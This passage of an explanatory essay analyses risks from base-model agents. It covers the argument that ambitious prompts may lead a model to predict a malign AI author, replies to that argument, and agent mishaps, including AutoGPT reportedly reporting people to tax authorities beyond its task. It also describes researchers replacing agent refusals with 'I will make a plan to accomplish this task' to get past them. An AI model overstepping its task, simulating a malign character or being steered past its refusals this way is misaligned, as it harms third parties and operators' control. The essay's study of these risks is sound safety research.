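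They treat a prompt as evidence about the world in which the text exists. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely the work of two brilliant people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. In the same way, if a prompt calls for work that people are very unlikely to produce, the model may predict that an AI wrote it, and some of the AIs that could have written it are malign. For a requested text $x$, the odds are

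$$\frac{P(\text{malign AI} \mid x)}{P(\text{human} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{malign AI})\,P(\text{malign AI})}{P(x \mid \text{human})\,P(\text{human})}.$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a malign superintelligence could make almost any text appear, so $P(x \mid \text{malign AI})$ is close to 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to such an AI already existing. If the prompt calls for a decent literature review, and a person has a 1 in 100 chance of producing one, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human author. If it calls for a complete solution to a famous unsolved problem by tomorrow, and a person has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing that, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the malign AI.

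For this to happen, the model only has to represent the possibility that a malign AI exists. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent or to have seen any text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting that person's advice would be foolish, even though the person is only human.

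The comparison is a good reason for distrust, but weaker support for the larger claim that the results could be catastrophic. Unreliability protects an operator from a harmful character only to the extent that the harm requires many correct steps. A model that can't finish most software repairs would also be bad at a deception that lasts for weeks, but it could still delete a folder with one command or write a misleading recommendation in one paragraph.

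Repeated runs make this hazard worse. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each run has an independent chance $p$ of producing a malign character, the operator can expect one after roughly $1/p$ runs. With a chance of 0.1%, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. But the runs aren't independent if the model already assigns all its probability to one kind of author for this kind of text, whether a human or a malign AI. In that case, repeated runs add no risk beyond that of the first.

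Hubinger and colleagues also warn against feeding a model's output back into it to get more work done, because a year's worth of research that seems to appear overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that took a year. A tool-use loop feeds output back at every step, but a log of someone slowly fixing a bug doesn't become less believable as it grows. In one of their examples, text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by crediting it to "an AI writer". When the credit came at the start, the model gave a human name instead. The model may have recognised its own style, but OpenAI had tuned it, so it may instead have learned in training to call itself an AI.

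One suggested remedy is to ask the model for less. The operator would write a series of increasingly ambitious prompts, measure whether the results improve, and stop when they no longer do. Asking for more than the model can deliver makes it more likely to predict text written by an AI, without producing better work. Today's base-model agents are well within the safe range by this standard, because any competent programmer could have written their software repairs. In these agents, a harmful character is more likely to come from a prompt or web page that resembles a story about one than from an overly ambitious request.

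### Replies to the argument

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter disagree with the more alarming conclusions people have drawn about imitation. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

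Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments that a hidden part of the imitator could take over. One is that good prediction requires a component that decides what to pay attention to, and that this component might seize resources to predict better. They reply that the component would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the computation, because its past choices never have, and a model of the world in which they do would be needlessly complicated.

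This is a good reply to the fear that the predictor itself has a hidden aim. It is a weaker reply to Hubinger and colleagues, who largely agree that imitating people is fairly safe but worry about a model that imitates AIs. Pretraining data now contains plenty of AI-written text, as well as fiction about murderous machines. Cohen and Hutter's argument also concerns extinction rather than smaller harms. Plenty of humans commit fraud or sabotage, so a very accurate imitation of a human could too.

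Critics of the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* also doubt that anyone can tell which condition a prompt creates in the model. If operators try prompts until the results look good, they no longer know whose work the model is predicting, and they lose the main advantage over reinforcement learning. Critics add that prompting alone gets less out of a model than training does, so a developer who relied on it would need a larger model to do the same work, and the larger model could be more dangerous. Defenders answer that developers will build the larger models anyway, so it is worth understanding how those models could go wrong.

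If a harmful character appears in a base model's text, the operator can discard the run and start again with a different prompt, and nothing in the model should resist. A post-trained model with a harmful aim of its own might have that aim in every run. This advantage of base models depends on the model being a pure predictor, and it helps only if the operator notices the character before the scaffold has run its commands.

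### When incompetence does the damage

Unreliability can cause harm as well as limit or delay it. An agent that acts erratically can do damage even without a malicious user or a hostile character.

In one of Kinniment and colleagues' runs, an agent built on Claude had to make sure that the program running it would restart after a crash. The agent guessed wrong about where the program was and wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong place. It then tested the script by trying to kill the program, and would have shut itself down if the researchers had not substituted a dummy. In the phishing run, another agent researched a different person with the same name as the target. In a real attack, that mistake might have protected the intended victim and brought a stranger into it.

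Agents can also do more than their task requires. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 forum post about such agents, repeats a claim by the British tax lawyer Dan Neidle about AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. AutoGPT was reportedly asked to find people who advertised tax avoidance schemes, and then tried to report them to the tax authority. The story is second-hand and, like Kinniment and colleagues' examples, almost certainly involves a post-trained model. For base models, the best evidence is that Qwen3.5-35B's failed software repairs often broke working features.

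Retries make this kind of harm worse, because every failed run is another chance for damage. If an agent needs eight attempts to succeed once on a live database, the effects of all eight remain in the data.

Accidents are easier to contain than attacks because an erratic agent isn't trying to get around its restrictions. Backups, limited permissions and human approval for irreversible actions should prevent most of the damage. Few people have a reason to connect an untuned base model to anything important when better agents are available. Accidents caused by base models are therefore probably a small hazard at present, but an incompetent agent can still cause harm.

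### Why the software audit says little about hostile agents

In Qin and colleagues' audit of their software tests, base models almost never tried to use the network, but every run opened with an agent doing honest work. If the opening instead showed an intruder looking for passwords, the model would likely continue the intrusion, and it would be predicting equally well in both cases. The low rate in the audit is therefore almost no evidence of how a model would behave after an opening like that.

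Kinniment and colleagues' tests show that a small change to the text can matter a lot, even in models that have learned to refuse. When an agent refused a step, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. This usually prevented further refusals. In the phishing run, the researchers had to do this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. They wanted to measure what the agents could do, regardless of whether the agents were inclined to do it. The network audit measured inclination, but only under friendly conditions. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, so a hostile prompt has less to overcome.

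Although the audit included 24,000 runs, it tested only 500 different openings, one for each task. Even thousands more runs from those openings would not show what the models do when the text introduces a different kind of agent.
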